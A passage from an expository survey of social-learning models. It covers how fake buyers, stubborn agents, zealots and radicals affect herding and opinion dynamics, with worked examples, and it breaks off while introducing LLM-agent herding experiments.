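*Seeding the Herd* (Chen and Papanastasiou, 2021) reaches a related result for a market where the seller knows the item's value and can insert a fake purchase. Policing strict enough to stop all fakery left neither the seller nor the consumers better off than no policing. In many cases, moderate policing raised both sides' payoffs. Tightening policing toward that level is still risky, because the paper also finds that stricter policing often leads to more manipulation and higher prices.

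### Two camps pulling in opposite directions

Han added a second camp that always declines, and describes it as compensating for the harm done by the first. His plots support this when the item is bad. They leave out the case where the item is good and the second camp pushes learners the wrong way, so we can't tell from them whether learners gain on average.

When the camps are the same size this is easy to calculate. Let each make up a share s of arrivals. The recorded action is then right with probability

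c = p(1 − 2s) + s,

whether the item is good or bad. A purchase and a refusal carry equal weight again, and at p = 0.7 a lead of two still starts a cascade as long as s is below about 24%. The formula for a queue without manipulators therefore applies, with c in place of p, and accuracy is c²/[c² + (1 − c)²].

With a 5% buying camp alone, accuracy is 79.8%. Adding a 5% refusing camp raises it to 81.9%, even though twice as many arrivals are now fake. At 10%, the second camp hardly matters (78.7% without it and 79.0% with it), and at 20% it cuts accuracy from 77.4% to 72.7%. Small opposed camps help because they restore the balance between purchases and refusals, but as they grow, the noise they add outweighs this benefit. Rival shills would therefore help a platform only while both camps were small.

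### Fixed agents who know the truth

Someone could also place fixed agents to help the learners. In *When is Society Susceptible to Manipulation?*, Mostagir, Ozdaglar and Siderius study a network where some agents know the truth and never change their minds. The other agents are learners, who repeatedly average their neighbours' beliefs with their own reading of the news. A strategic outsider pays to send false news to chosen learners, who can't tell it from real news. Without the outsider, every learner would eventually find the truth.

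How many truth-tellers the learners need depends on the network. Suppose everybody listens to everybody, each learner gives equal weight to all n agents and to its own news, and the outsider targets every learner. If there are m truth-tellers, a learner's belief x in the falsehood settles where

x = [1 + (n − m)x]/(n + 1), which gives x = 1/(m + 1).

Two truth-tellers limit belief in the falsehood to a third whether there are ten learners or ten million, because each learner hears directly from only one false source, its own news, and from m true ones. Everything else it hears is repetition. Mostagir and colleagues prove that in any sufficiently dense network a fixed number of truth-tellers is enough, wherever they are.

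A ring is much harder to protect. If each learner splits its weight evenly between its own news and one neighbour, the learner next to a truth-teller gives the falsehood a 50% chance, the next one 75% and the one after that 87.5%. The number of truth-tellers must grow in proportion to the ring, and they must be evenly spaced, because a block of them side by side protects the learners no better than one. In an echo chamber, even a large number of truth-tellers can fail completely. When half the population knows the truth but forms one tight group, with a single link to an equally tight group of learners, the outsider can still mislead the learners.

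Mostagir and colleagues also ran their model on a real advice network from an Indian village, with 144 people and 320 links. One truth-teller with seven contacts made manipulation unprofitable, so the outsider stayed away. When the only truth-teller had two contacts, the outsider targeted 67 people and misled all but three of the learners. In a version where learners needed less persuading to take the wrong action, two well-placed truth-tellers protected the village, but five badly placed ones did not.

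Relying heavily on others protects the learners in this model, although it causes the trouble in the queue. If all learners give their own news very little weight, even one truth-teller eventually convinces everyone of the truth. The learners are most vulnerable when they mix their own news with their neighbours' views, because false news then reaches some of them directly and spreads to the rest. Making all learners a little more sceptical of their own news can therefore increase manipulation, since they rely more on neighbours, some of whom the outsider has already misled.

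### Truth-tellers against investigators

In that model, truth-tellers may fail to help, but they never do harm. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, simulated a setting in which truth-tellers do harm. Each of the 900 agents is a deceiver, a truth-teller or an investigator. Investigators tell the truth and also give up some of their score to check what others say. Agents tend to copy partners who score better than they do. A fixed share of agents, called committed agents, never change type.

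The scores explain most of what follows. In the main runs, a deceiver gains 0.1 when it meets a truth-teller, an investigator gains 0.15 when it meets a deceiver, and a truth-teller gains 0.25 when it meets an investigator, because checking lowers the investigator's score. In each case the other party loses the same amount. As in rock-paper-scissors, every strategy beats one rival and loses to the other, and the population tends to cycle through all three. Committed truth-tellers always give deceivers someone to exploit, and they also outscore the investigators who would keep deceivers in check. Committed investigators lower deceivers' scores and let the adaptive agents tell the truth without doing the checking themselves.

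The table gives the strongest response that Song and colleagues report for each network, as a fraction of the agents who can still switch. For the scale-free network, in which a few agents have very many links, that response is the peak at low shares.

| Network | Committed truth-tellers | Committed investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 13% of agents: 85.1% deceive | 29% of agents: 66.0% tell the truth |
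| Fully connected | 30% of agents: about 70% deceive | 20% of agents: about 80% tell the truth |
| Scale-free | 2% of agents: 88.8% deceive | 1% of agents: 74.1% tell the truth |

Beyond these peaks, adding more committed agents of either kind weakened the effect. On the scale-free network, the effect fell and then rose to a second, lower peak at around 30%.

The two models differ on truth-tellers because their learners respond to different things. The learners in Mostagir and colleagues' model take in what a truth-teller says, whereas the adaptive agents in Song and colleagues' model only copy whatever scores well. An honest agent therefore affects these adaptive agents mainly as somebody to exploit. The case for investigators also generously assumes that an investigator never mistakes a lie for the truth. Song and colleagues list fallible checking among the extensions still to be tested,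 along with placing the committed agents deliberately instead of at random.

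## What if the learners do not know how many manipulators there are?

Poojary and Berry assume that every learner knows the exact share of manipulators, ε, which real buyers rarely do. The share that learners believe in determines the discount weight η, and therefore how many purchases it takes to start a cascade, while the true share determines how often purchases appear. The formulas still work when the two shares differ. Poojary and Berry don't work out such cases, so the figures in the next two subsections are calculations from their model, all at p = 0.7.

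If the learners' belief stays fixed, adding manipulators always helps the manipulators, because turning a refusal into a purchase can only raise the walk, and the marks at which a cascade starts don't move. For example, if learners believe that 31% of arrivals are manipulators and don't notice when the true share rises from 31% to 32%, a bad item's chance of a buying cascade goes up from 36.0% to 37.2%. If they learn of the change, the chance falls to 22.0% instead. Backfire comes entirely from the learners' suspicion. An honest seller of a good item, wrongly suspected of a tiny amount of fakery, suffers the full drop in the chance of a buying cascade, from 84.5% to about 75%.

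### Learners who take every purchase at face value

Naive learners believe that nobody is faking, so they count every purchase at full weight, and a lead of two starts a cascade, as in the queue without manipulators. Only the frequency of purchases changes. For a bad item it is

p_f = 1 − p + pε,

and the chance of a buying cascade is

p_f² / [p_f² + (1 − p_f)²].

The chance that naive learners settle on buying a bad item rises steadily with ε, so adding manipulators never backfires. At ε = 31.4%, p_f is 0.52 and the chance is 54%. For learners who know ε, the chance falls from 36.5% just below that threshold to 21.5% just above it. Once manipulators make up more than 28.6% of arrivals, naive learners are more likely to settle on buying a bad item than on refusing it.

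| True share of manipulators | Bad item bought: naive learners | Bad item bought: learners who know ε | Average accuracy: naive | Average accuracy: know ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.4% | 14.5% | 84.2% | 80.5% |
| 5% | 20.2% | 17.7% | 83.0% | 79.8% |
| 10% | 25.6% | 22.0% | 81.2% | 78.7% |
| 20% | 38.2% | 26.0% | 76.4% | 77.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 27.5% | 59.7% | 75.6% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 32.9% | 50.2% | 73.3% |

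The accuracy columns assume that half of all items are good. They show that naive learners as a group are right more often than learners who know ε when the share of manipulators is at most about 18.5%. After one purchase and one refusal, naive learners need two more refusals before they all refuse, while learners who know ε need only one. More of the naive learners' signals therefore get onto the record. They buy more bad items but miss far fewer good ones. Any single learner would still do better to know ε, given the record it sees.

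That comparison assumes that a refusal cascade lasts forever, which is doubtful for naive learners. During such a cascade every learner refuses, so any purchase must come from a manipulator. Learners who know about manipulators ignore it. Naive learners believe there are no manipulators, so they expect no purchases. If they see one, they might dismiss it as a mistake or conclude that somebody acted on a high signal. Bohren (2016), in *Informational herding with model misspecification*, considers the second explanation plausible, because in experiments some people follow their own signal when they should join the herd.

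If naive learners read purchases this way, and correctly ignore the refusals of people who would have refused anyway, persistence wins. One fake purchase brings the lead of refusals down from two to one, and the next learner's own signal matters again. The item may slip back into a refusal cascade, but another fake purchase will reopen the question. A buying cascade, by contrast, is never interrupted, because nobody in it declines. A bad item therefore ends in a buying cascade with certainty, however small the share of manipulators. With 10% of arrivals faking, this takes about 100 arrivals on average, and with 1% about 1,700. (If the learners also count every refusal in the cascade as fresh evidence, manipulators are certain to win only when they make up at least half of arrivals.)

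### Learners who suspect too much

Over-suspicious learners give honest purchases too little weight but count every refusal in full. Suppose nobody is faking, but learners believe that a third of arrivals are. Each purchase then multiplies their odds that the item is good by 1.5, when it should multiply them by 2.33. After two purchases, they put the chance that the item is good at 69%, when it is really 84.5%. A learner with a low signal then estimates 49% and declines, although the true chance given that signal is 70%. Two purchases followed by two refusals are balanced evidence, but they lead every later learner to decline.

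A good item's chance of a buying cascade falls from 84.5% to 55.7%, and a bad item's from 15.5% to 3.3%. Average accuracy drops to 76.2%. The mistake hurts bad sellers, as intended, but it hurts good sellers far more.

Excess suspicion also widens the range in which manipulation backfires. If the learners believe the share of manipulators is one third when it is really 10%, a bad item succeeds only 6.6% of the time. The true share would have to reach about 25% for the success rate to match the 15.5% of an honest, trusted market. The manipulators are to blame for this loss only if they caused the suspicion. If learners would have been just as suspicious anyway, the seller gains by hiring them.

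Accuracy falls because learners discount purchases but not refusals. Suppose they instead gave both the same reduced weight, perhaps because they think other people's signals are only 60% accurate. Each action would then shift the odds by a factor of 1.5, and a cascade would need a lead of three purchases or three refusals. The cascade would be correct with probability 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or 92.7%. As a group, learners who underestimate the accuracy of one another's signals therefore do better than learners who judge it correctly.

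### Underrating everyone equally

*The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2023) proves a long-run version of this. Its agents act one after another and read their own signals correctly, but all share a mistaken view of how good each other's signals are. They are condescending if they underrate those signals. There are no manipulators, and signals can be arbitrarily strong, so agents who judged each other correctly would eventually settle on the right action.

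A number α describes how rare very persuasive signals are. When q is small, the chance of a signal that lowers the item's probability of being good to q or less is roughly q^α. A signal that lowers it to 1% turns up about once in a hundred draws if α = 1, and about once in ten thousand if α = 2. The agents believe that α̃ is the value for other people's signals, and condescension means that α̃ is larger than α.

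The outcome depends on how long a run of identical actions can last. After n purchases in a row, the agents' remaining doubt about the item is about n^(−1/α̃), and an agent breaks the run only if its own signal is strong enough to outweigh the record. If the item is bad, the chance of this at step n is about n^(−α/α̃). If it is good, the chance is smaller, about n^(−(α+1)/α̃). When such chances add up to infinity over the whole queue, somebody is certain to break the run. When the sum is finite, the run may last forever. A sum of terms n^(−k) is infinite when k is at most 1, which gives three cases:

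- If α̃ is below α, agents trust others too much, and a wrong herd can last forever.
- If α̃ is above α but by less than 1, every wrong run breaks and a right one can last. The expected number of agents who choose wrongly is finite.
- If α̃ exceeds α by 1 or more, even right herds break, and agents keep switching between the two actions forever.

With mild condescension, the expected number of errors is finite for any α, whereas with correct beliefs it is finite only when α is below 1. A mildly condescending agent acts less wisely than it could, but its action reveals more of its private signal, which helps later agents more than it hurts the agent itself. The theorem doesn't specify how large the finite number is, so it guarantees little for a group of twenty agents. The guarantee also doesn't extend to learners who suspect only one of the two actions.

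### Misjudging how much others copy

Bohren's learners make a different mistake. Some of her agents see all earlier actions as well as their own signal, while the rest see only their own signal and act on it. Those who see the history misjudge how many others see it too, so in effect they misjudge how much of the record is copying.

If learners badly underestimate the copying, they treat each repetition as new evidence. Their beliefs quickly harden, and they may become permanently convinced of the wrong answer. If they badly overestimate it, they dismiss actions that agree with the prevailing view as imitation and read every contrary action as a strong private signal. Their beliefs then swing back and forth and never settle. Learners discover the truth with certainty if their estimate falls within an intermediate range, and the true share is strictly inside that range.

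Small mistakes about how many agents copy are harmless here because the agents who see only their own signal keep supplying evidence. Bohren measures the average change in the learners' log-odds when they are close to certain. If their belief about copying is correct, this drift is towards the truth, even when they are nearly certain of the falsehood. A slight error changes the drift's size but not its direction. When few enough agents see the history, the learners can believe that nobody copies and still end up right. In one of her examples, the limit is 10% of agents.

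The timing of a correction also matters in her model. Learners who correctly judge how much others copy reach the truth no matter when a public authority releases its information, but those who underestimate copying need it early, because a late release has to be stronger or more frequent to overturn their beliefs.

Evidence is mixed on whether people give others' choices too much or too little weight. Bohren cites an experiment in which experts had better signals than the other participants and should have followed those signals even against the herd. They did so in 65% of cases after two identical actions but in only 15% after five or more, as if each repeated action were new evidence. Arieli and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 13 experiments in which people gave others' choices less weight than would have maximized their own payoffs. These results are about people and don't show how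 a group of programs would err.

### When a tiny error is enough

In *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) reached a much more alarming conclusion, with fake recommenders as one of their examples. In their model, a large population judges a product whose quality can take any value in a range. Each person gets one private signal about the quality at the start. In every later period, each person meets another at random, sees whether that person recommends the product, and updates by Bayes' rule. Tastes differ, and some people recommend the product regardless of its quality. If everybody knows how common each type of person is, everybody eventually learns the quality despite the fake recommenders.

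If people even slightly underestimate the share of fake recommenders, they all become certain that the product has the highest possible quality, whatever its true quality. If they overestimate the share, they all become certain that it has the lowest.

A made-up example shows how the error builds up. Let quality run from 0 to 1, and suppose that when genuine customers think the quality is x, a fraction 0.1 + 0.8x of them recommend the product. Fakes make up 11% of the population, but everyone thinks they make up 10%. The true quality is 0.2, and at first everyone believes this. Then 26% of genuine customers recommend the product, and people expect to see 33.4% of the whole population recommending it. They see 34.1%, so they conclude that the quality is 0.21. This belief leads more of them to recommend the product, and the next count is again higher than expected. Their estimate of the quality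 reaches 0.30 after ten rounds and 1 after about 180.

The beliefs run away because nothing ties them to the product. People keep learning from what others recommend, which depends on what others believe, while their own first signals count for less and less. Frick and colleagues describe such learning as decoupled from the true state, and they trace their disagreement with Bohren to this point. In Bohren's model, agents who act on their own signals always keep the record tied to the truth. A steady supply of new private signals would do the same. If those sources are weak enough, beliefs can again end up almost anywhere.

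Frick and colleagues add more sophisticated people, who know the true mix of types and how many others are mistaken about it. These people learn the truth and keep the others close to it, provided the others' error is small. But if the sophisticated people are slightly wrong about how many others are mistaken, both groups can settle on the same false belief.

However, a small enough error does no harm when there are only a few possible qualities and people meet at random, because a small surprise isn't enough to change which quality they believe in. Frick and colleagues report that this protection disappears when everyone watches a public record, at least where people's tastes vary enough to prevent cascades. In Poojary and Berry's queue, cascades usually stop the learning before an error can build up, which is why an unnoticed 1% share of manipulators raises a bad item's chance only from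 15.5% to 16.4%. The naive learners who kept counting purchases during a refusal cascade lacked this protection and ended up buying every time. It can therefore be better to stop a group's deliberation early, since a small error has only a small effect over a fixed number of rounds.

### Estimating the share from the record

Learners could instead start with a range of possible values for ε and revise it as they watch. Neither Poojary and Berry's theorems nor Han's extension covers such learners, though there are some general results.

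If the learners' range of possible manipulator shares includes the true one and their initial probabilities are right, they can't be led to certainty in the same falsehood regardless of the facts, unlike the people in Frick and colleagues' model. By the averaging argument for signals of many strengths, the odds that a bad item is good must still average 1. A buying cascade at p = 0.7 needs odds above 7:3, so the chance of one on a bad item is below 3/7, or 42.9%. This limit applies to the average over the values of ε that the learners considered possible, so the chance may be greater when the share is unexpectedly high.

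The learners may never find out how many manipulators there are. Suppose a long run of buyers all act on their own signals and 73% buy. A good item with 10% manipulators would produce this rate, and so would a bad item with 61%. A rate below 70% could only come from a bad item. Frick and colleagues point out this kind of ambiguity and cite work by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz showing that even slight uncertainty about how signals work can cause lasting disagreement. Seeing only actions makes the task harder. *Learning about Informativeness* (2024) explains that an observer who saw the private signals would eventually learn whether their source was any good, but actions carry less information and are correlated, because each agent draws on earlier ones.

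Learners can't infer ε from a buying cascade, because everybody buys whatever the share of manipulators is. In a refusal cascade only manipulators buy, so learners can infer ε from the rate of purchases and reinterpret the earlier record. Suppose they think there is an 85% chance that half of arrivals are manipulators and a 15% chance that there are none. Two purchases and then two refusals start a refusal cascade, in which a learner with a high signal gives the item a 48.5% chance of being good. If the fifth arrival also refuses, manipulators seem less likely and the two early purchases more credible. A learner with a high signal now puts the chance at 52.4% and buys, which breaks the cascade. If the fifth arrival buys, the learners know that manipulators are present. The chance falls to 42.3% and the cascade becomes permanent, so a single fake purchase prevents the recovery that a refusal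 would have allowed.

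## In which models does stubbornness simply win?

Most of the learners discussed so far apply Bayes' rule, though some misjudge the number of manipulators. Many other models use simpler learners, which average their neighbors' opinions or copy one of them without considering why anyone holds those opinions. These rules are less demanding than full Bayesian reasoning. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (2026) explains that they limit how much information each agent has to keep, and lists robotics and distributed detection among the fields where groups of devices try to learn the same fact.

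### Averaging

In the model named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, an opinion is a number, such as the probability that an item is good. In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'.

Take three agents. S always holds the opinion 1. A and B are learners who start at 0. A gives S a weight of only 10%, itself 50% and B 40%. B splits its weight evenly between itself and A, and never hears from S at all. The rules are

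A(next) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × A + 0.4 × B,

B(next) = 0.5 × A + 0.5 × B.

After one round A is at 0.1 and B is still at 0. After two rounds they are at 0.15 and 0.05, after ten at 0.45 and 0.38, and after fifty at 0.94 and 0.93. Both can stop changing only at 1, because B stops only when it equals A, and A's rule then becomes A = 0.1 + 0.9 × A, whose only solution is 1.

Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2020), in *On the Impact of Random Actions on Opinion Dynamics*, proved that this holds for a network of any size. If the learners can all influence one another, directly or through others, only one of them needs to put a little trust in the stubborn agent. An earlier proof had required every learner to trust that agent.

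The whole group still ends up agreeing with the stubborn agent when learners see only yes-or-no actions, each drawn at random with a probability equal to the acting agent's opinion. So seeing only actions can't be what protects agents from manipulators in the cascade model.

### An anchor in one's first belief

A variant by the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen gives each learner some lasting attachment to its starting opinion. Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, treat it alongside DeGroot's rule, and researchers have since fitted it to groups of LLM agents. The equation is

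x_i(t + 1) = λ_i × Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + (1 − λ_i) × x_i(0).

Here x_i(t) is agent i's opinion in round t, and x_i(0) is its first opinion. The weight w_ij is how much agent i listens to agent j, and each agent's weights, including the one on itself, add up to 1. The parameter λ_i, between 0 and 1, is the agent's susceptibility to influence, and 1 − λ_i is the anchor. With λ_i = 1 the equation is DeGroot's, and with λ_i = 0 the agent never changes its opinion.

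Give A and B an anchor of 20% and keep the other weights as they were. At the steady state B = 0.8 × (0.5A + 0.5B), so B is two thirds of A. Substituting this into A = 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.5A + 0.4B) gives A = 0.21 and B = 0.14. Even much smaller anchors make a large difference:

| Anchor (1 − λ) | A settles at | B settles at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.14 |

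The anchor has such a large effect because it acts in every round, as the stubborn agent does, and A gives the stubborn agent only a 10% weight. But the anchor only limits the stubborn agent's gains. If a second agent joins S, and A now gives the pair 20% of its weight and itself 40%, A still rises to 0.34 and B to 0.23 with a 20% anchor. An anchor also keeps the learner closer to its initial belief, whether true or false, so it would limit a truth-teller's influence just as much.

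### Learning the truth and then forgetting it

The learners in both of these models receive no evidence after the start. Vial and Subramanian (2019), in *Local non-Bayesian social learning with stubborn agents*, showed that even a steady supply of evidence defeats a few stubborn agents only for a while.

In this model, the truth is a number θ, and "bots" insist that it is 0. Each learner keeps two running tallies of evidence, one for 1 and one for 0, and its belief is the first tally's share of the total. Each round, the learner gets a new observation, which favours 1 with probability θ, and adds it to its tallies. It then mixes them with the average of its neighbours' tallies, giving the neighbours weight w. A bot's tally for 1 is always empty, and its tally for 0 is as large as any learner's could be.

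Suppose bots make up a share b of the agents that a typical learner listens to. A learner's tally for 1 then gains (1 − w)θ per round on average from new observations, but loses a fraction wb of its current size, because the bots have nothing to contribute. It levels off at (1 − w)θ/(wb), while the tally for 0 keeps growing. If the tallies start empty, the average belief after t rounds is about

θ × (1 − e^(−m))/m, with m = wbt.

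With θ = 0.8, w = 0.5 and one bot in every hundred sources, the belief is 0.78 after 10 rounds, 0.63 after 100 and 0.16 after 1,000. It drops below one half after about 200 rounds. The learners still receive as much good evidence as before, but they keep losing a fraction of what they have stored.

Vial and Subramanian's theorem covers large random networks in which the discussion lasts T rounds. If T × b shrinks towards zero as the network grows, a typical learner ends up at the truth, and if it grows without limit, the learner ends up believing the bots. They describe the change as sudden, since learners know the truth at time b^(−0.99) and have forgotten it by b^(−1.01), but this is only true in the limit. With one bot in a million sources, those times are about 870,000 and 1.15 million rounds, and the belief in the example above falls only from 0.65 to 0.61 between them. Making bots ten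 times rarer gives the learners ten times as long before the bots win them over, so a test that stops after a few rounds could make a group look safe when it isn't.

Vial and Subramanian also found that the best targets for an adversary with a limited number of bots are people who have many followers but follow few others, because each bot then makes up a large part of what they read. On real social networks, a quick randomised version of this strategy disrupted learning more than simpler rules for combining the two criteria.

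### Copying a neighbour

Physicists often study an even simpler learner in the voter model, where a randomly chosen agent adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. If nobody is stubborn and everyone has the same number of neighbours, the chance that a finite group ends up unanimously holding an opinion equals the share that held it at the start.

Mobilia's *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* adds one zealot to an infinite population that is evenly divided at first. The zealot is the older, biased kind, not a fixed-action agent. On a line or a flat grid, it eventually wins over every voter. On a three-dimensional grid it doesn't, and its influence fades in proportion to distance. For one setting of the zealot's strength, a voter four links away ends up agreeing with it only 51.7% of the time.

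The dimension matters because each voter copied its opinion from a neighbour, who had copied it from another, and this chain traced backwards is a random walk through the grid. A random walk on a line or a flat grid is certain to reach the zealot eventually, but one in three dimensions may never do so. The zealot also wins extremely slowly on a flat grid. By Mobilia's formula for long times, a voter ten links away has a 75% chance of agreeing with the zealot after about 10,000 updates per voter, but the chance does not reach 95% until about 10^20 updates per voter.

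*On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) showed that if learners can copy anyone, including zealots who never change their minds, the average share of learners on each side equals that side's share of the zealots. With 120 zealots against 60, two thirds of the learners side with the larger camp on average, however the learners started out. An extra zealot always helps its own camp, but helps less as the camp grows.

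The number of zealots also determines how far opinion swings around that average, while the size of the population hardly matters. With one zealot on each side, every split of the learners is equally likely over time. With fifty on each side, the split typically stays within about five percentage points of even, whether the population is a thousand or a million. A few opposed zealots can therefore prevent a lasting majority in a very large group.

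Zealots can also beat a better option. Njougouo, Tuci and colleagues (2024), in *On the role of zealots in a best-of-n problem*, simulated 1,000 agents choosing between two options. Supporters of the worse one spread their opinion only 90% as effectively. Without zealots, voter-model copiers always agreed on the better option, but 150 zealots for the worse one took the whole population, even from poorly connected positions. In a fully mixed population, their equations imply that the better option keeps a share of

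(1 − Q − z)/(1 − Q),

where Q is the worse option's relative quality and z is the share of zealots. With Q = 0.9, 5% zealots cut the better option's support from everybody to half, and 10% eliminate it. A quality advantage of 10% is thus worth exactly as much as 10% of the population refusing to listen.

Njougouo and colleagues found that zealots had only a marginal effect on learners who follow the majority of all their neighbours. This result depends on where the population starts. Half of the agents, including the zealots, began with the worse option, and in a fully mixed population that option would need a 52.6% share to appear to be the majority. If zealots pushed it past that share, everyone would adopt it.

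### When influence grows faster or slower than a group

In the voter model, doubling the number of people who hold an opinion doubles the chance that a learner adopts it. *Breaking co-existence* (Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when influence is not proportional to numbers. In its model, a group that makes up a share s of the population has influence s^k. If k = 2, doubling a group's size quadruples its influence, as when a learner switches only after meeting two people in a row who disagree with it. If k = ½, a group must quadruple in size to double its influence, so small groups have disproportionate influence.

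The table follows from their equations for a very large population in which all the learners start out opposed to the zealots.

| Share of zealots | Learners won if k = ½ | Learners won if k = 1 | Learners won if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | all | 2% |
| 15% | 57% | all | 6% |
| 20% | 59% | all | all |
| 50% | 71% | all | all |

When k = 1, any positive share of zealots eventually converts everybody, and a larger share does it faster. When zealots make up 10% of agents, the number of opponents halves about every seven updates per agent.

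When k = 2, the population moves to the zealots' side once their share passes a tipping point of 3 − 2√2, or about 17.2%. Just below that point, only about 15% of the learners side with the zealots, because a small group has very little influence. The tipping point also depends on the learners' starting positions. If they start evenly divided, 10% zealots are enough to convert them all.

When k = ½, zealots gain ground quickly but never convert everyone. Without them, the population would settle at an even split, and 10% zealots shift that split only to 55% in their favor. Even when zealots make up 90% of the population, about 8% of the learners still disagree with them, because each dissenter becomes more persuasive as dissenters become rarer. Kitching and colleagues note that experiments with people have found influence of this kind. This makes the ordinary voter model, in which zealots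 win easily, less convincing as a guide to human groups.

Enough zealots can still force agreement on learners who have preferences. In another of Kitching and colleagues' models, half of the learners prefer one opinion and half prefer the other. A learner who meets a disagreeing agent is more likely to switch if that takes it to the opinion it prefers. If the chances of switching towards and away from the preferred opinion are 60% and 40%, agreement with the zealots becomes stable once zealots exceed 7.7% of the population. If the chances are 75% and 25%, zealots must exceed 40%.

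### Why extra manipulators cannot backfire on these learners

In all of these models, seeing more support for an opinion never moves a learner away from it, so stubbornness can't backfire. Imagine two copies of a population, identical except that a manipulator has replaced one learner in the second, and let the same random events happen in both. At the start, every agent in the second copy is at least as close to the manipulator's opinion as the same agent in the first. Each update preserves this, because every learner in the second copy sees at least as much support for that opinion. The manipulator therefore can't reduce support for its opinion, though it may not increase it either.

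The argument also applies to the queue of buyers when their belief about the share of manipulators stays fixed, which is why backfire disappeared in that case. It fails when buyers learn that the share has risen, because they then find the same purchases less persuasive. It also fails for the adaptive agents in Song and colleagues' simulation, who could respond to more truth-tellers by turning to deception. To find other models in which manipulation backfires, we should look for learners who can respond to more support for a position by moving away from it.

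### Too many radicals, too few converts

Adding stubborn agents can backfire when learners listen only to opinions close to their own. In Hegselmann and Krause's bounded-confidence model, each learner averages all the opinions within a distance d of its own and ignores the rest. In *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders*, Hegselmann (2014) added radicals, who share a fixed opinion near one end of the scale, and found that this can reduce the number of learners who end up agreeing with them. He and Krause developed the model further in 2015.

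Three learners starting at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are enough to reproduce the effect when d = 0.3 and the radicals are at 1.

| Radicals | Final opinions of the three learners |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0.44, 0.44, 1 |

With one radical, the top learner averages 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and so stays at 0.75. It is still close enough to the middle learner, at 0.5, to pull it gradually upwards, and the middle learner pulls up the bottom one. After eight rounds, the middle and bottom learners are close enough to the radical to include it in their averages, and all three learners end up at 1.

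With two radicals, the top learner averages 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1 and moves to 0.8125. The middle learner is still at 0.5, now 0.3125 away, and stops listening to it. The top learner goes on to join the radicals, but it was the only link between them and the other two learners, who settle together at 0.4375. Two radicals therefore convert two fewer learners than one does.

Measured by the number of converts, this is only marginal backfire, since two radicals still convert one learner and zero radicals would convert none. Overall backfire can occur with other goals. Suppose the three learners vote on a proposal, and each supports it if their opinion is above 0.45. The proposal passes unanimously without radicals but fails by two votes to one with two radicals, because the two unconverted learners end up further from the radicals' opinion than they would have without any radicals.

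Hegselmann's simulations used 50 learners and between 1 and 50 radicals at 0.9. For some values of d, the number of converts fell slightly but steadily as radicals were added. For others, a few radicals converted nobody, a larger group suddenly converted everybody, and a still larger one converted fewer again. In a version where contact with radicals also makes learners less open-minded, the radicals could convert everybody only if the learners started out much more open-minded. He cautioned that he had run each setting only once, with the learners evenly spaced at the start, and that this spacing might affect the results.

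Glass and Glass (2020), in *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics*, set two stubborn groups against each other and averaged the results over many runs, using random starting opinions instead of evenly spaced ones. They too found many cases in which a medium-sized group did best, so the effect does not depend on even spacing. With 200 learners, d = 0.2 and the groups at opposite ends of the scale, a group of fewer than 15 won almost no learners, one of about 40 won 70 to 80, and larger ones won only 40 to 50.

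This also applies to a single prominent agent, because in this model a group of radicals has the same effect as one leader whose opinion is counted several times. *Characteristics of successful opinion leaders in a bounded confidence model* (2016) found that a higher reputation wins a leader more followers when learners listen to a wide range of opinions, but can reduce its following when they don't.

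Bounded-confidence learners give each radical within reach the same weight as any other agent, whether or not they know about manipulation. An extra radical backfires by persuading its nearest listener too quickly. Hiding an increase in manipulators turns a loss into a gain in Poojary and Berry's queue, but it would change nothing in a bounded-confidence model. An experimenter could therefore tell the two kinds of backfire apart by separately varying the number of manipulators and what the learners are told about it.

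A manipulator can also avoid losing contact with learners by moving. *Opinion dynamics with manipulative agents* (2025) considers agents who want to change position drastically without losing the learners who already rely on them. In the three-learner example, two manipulators could start at 0.75 instead of 1. After three rounds, all the learners are at 0.66. The manipulators can then move to 0.95 and, a round later, to 1, staying within 0.3 of the learners throughout, and all three learners follow them to the end of the scale. The backfire therefore depends on the manipulators' rigidity as well as their number, and a patient manipulator can avoid it by moving in stages.

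It also depends on learners ignoring any opinion beyond the limit. If they gave distant opinions even a small fixed weight, the radicals would still slightly influence the two learners left at 0.44, who would eventually reach 1, as in DeGroot's model. The second radical would then only delay their conversion, although in a discussion with few rounds that could change the decision.

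## Do LLM agents herd, and do they discount what others do?

Manipulators backfire in Poojary and Berry's queue because learners give a purchase less weight when it might be fake. LLM agents may not discount purchases this way. If they copied whatever they saw, every extra manipulator would help the manipulators' cause. Manipulators could not influence them if they ignored one another. Experiments without manipulators show how much weight LLM agents give one another's choices.

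### The Music Lab with LLM agents

In the 2006 Music Lab experiment, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They divided the participants among nine separate "worlds" that offered the same songs. In eight worlds, participants saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. In the ninth, the independent world, they did not. Seeing the counts made the songs' success more unequal, and the winning songs varied more from world to world.

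Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, ran a version with 13 language models and 168,480 agents. They generated 48 new songs, to reduce the risk that the songs were in a model's training data, and presented each one as a title and lyrics. Every agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and favourite genres. Each agent saw all 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. Each recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent's turn.

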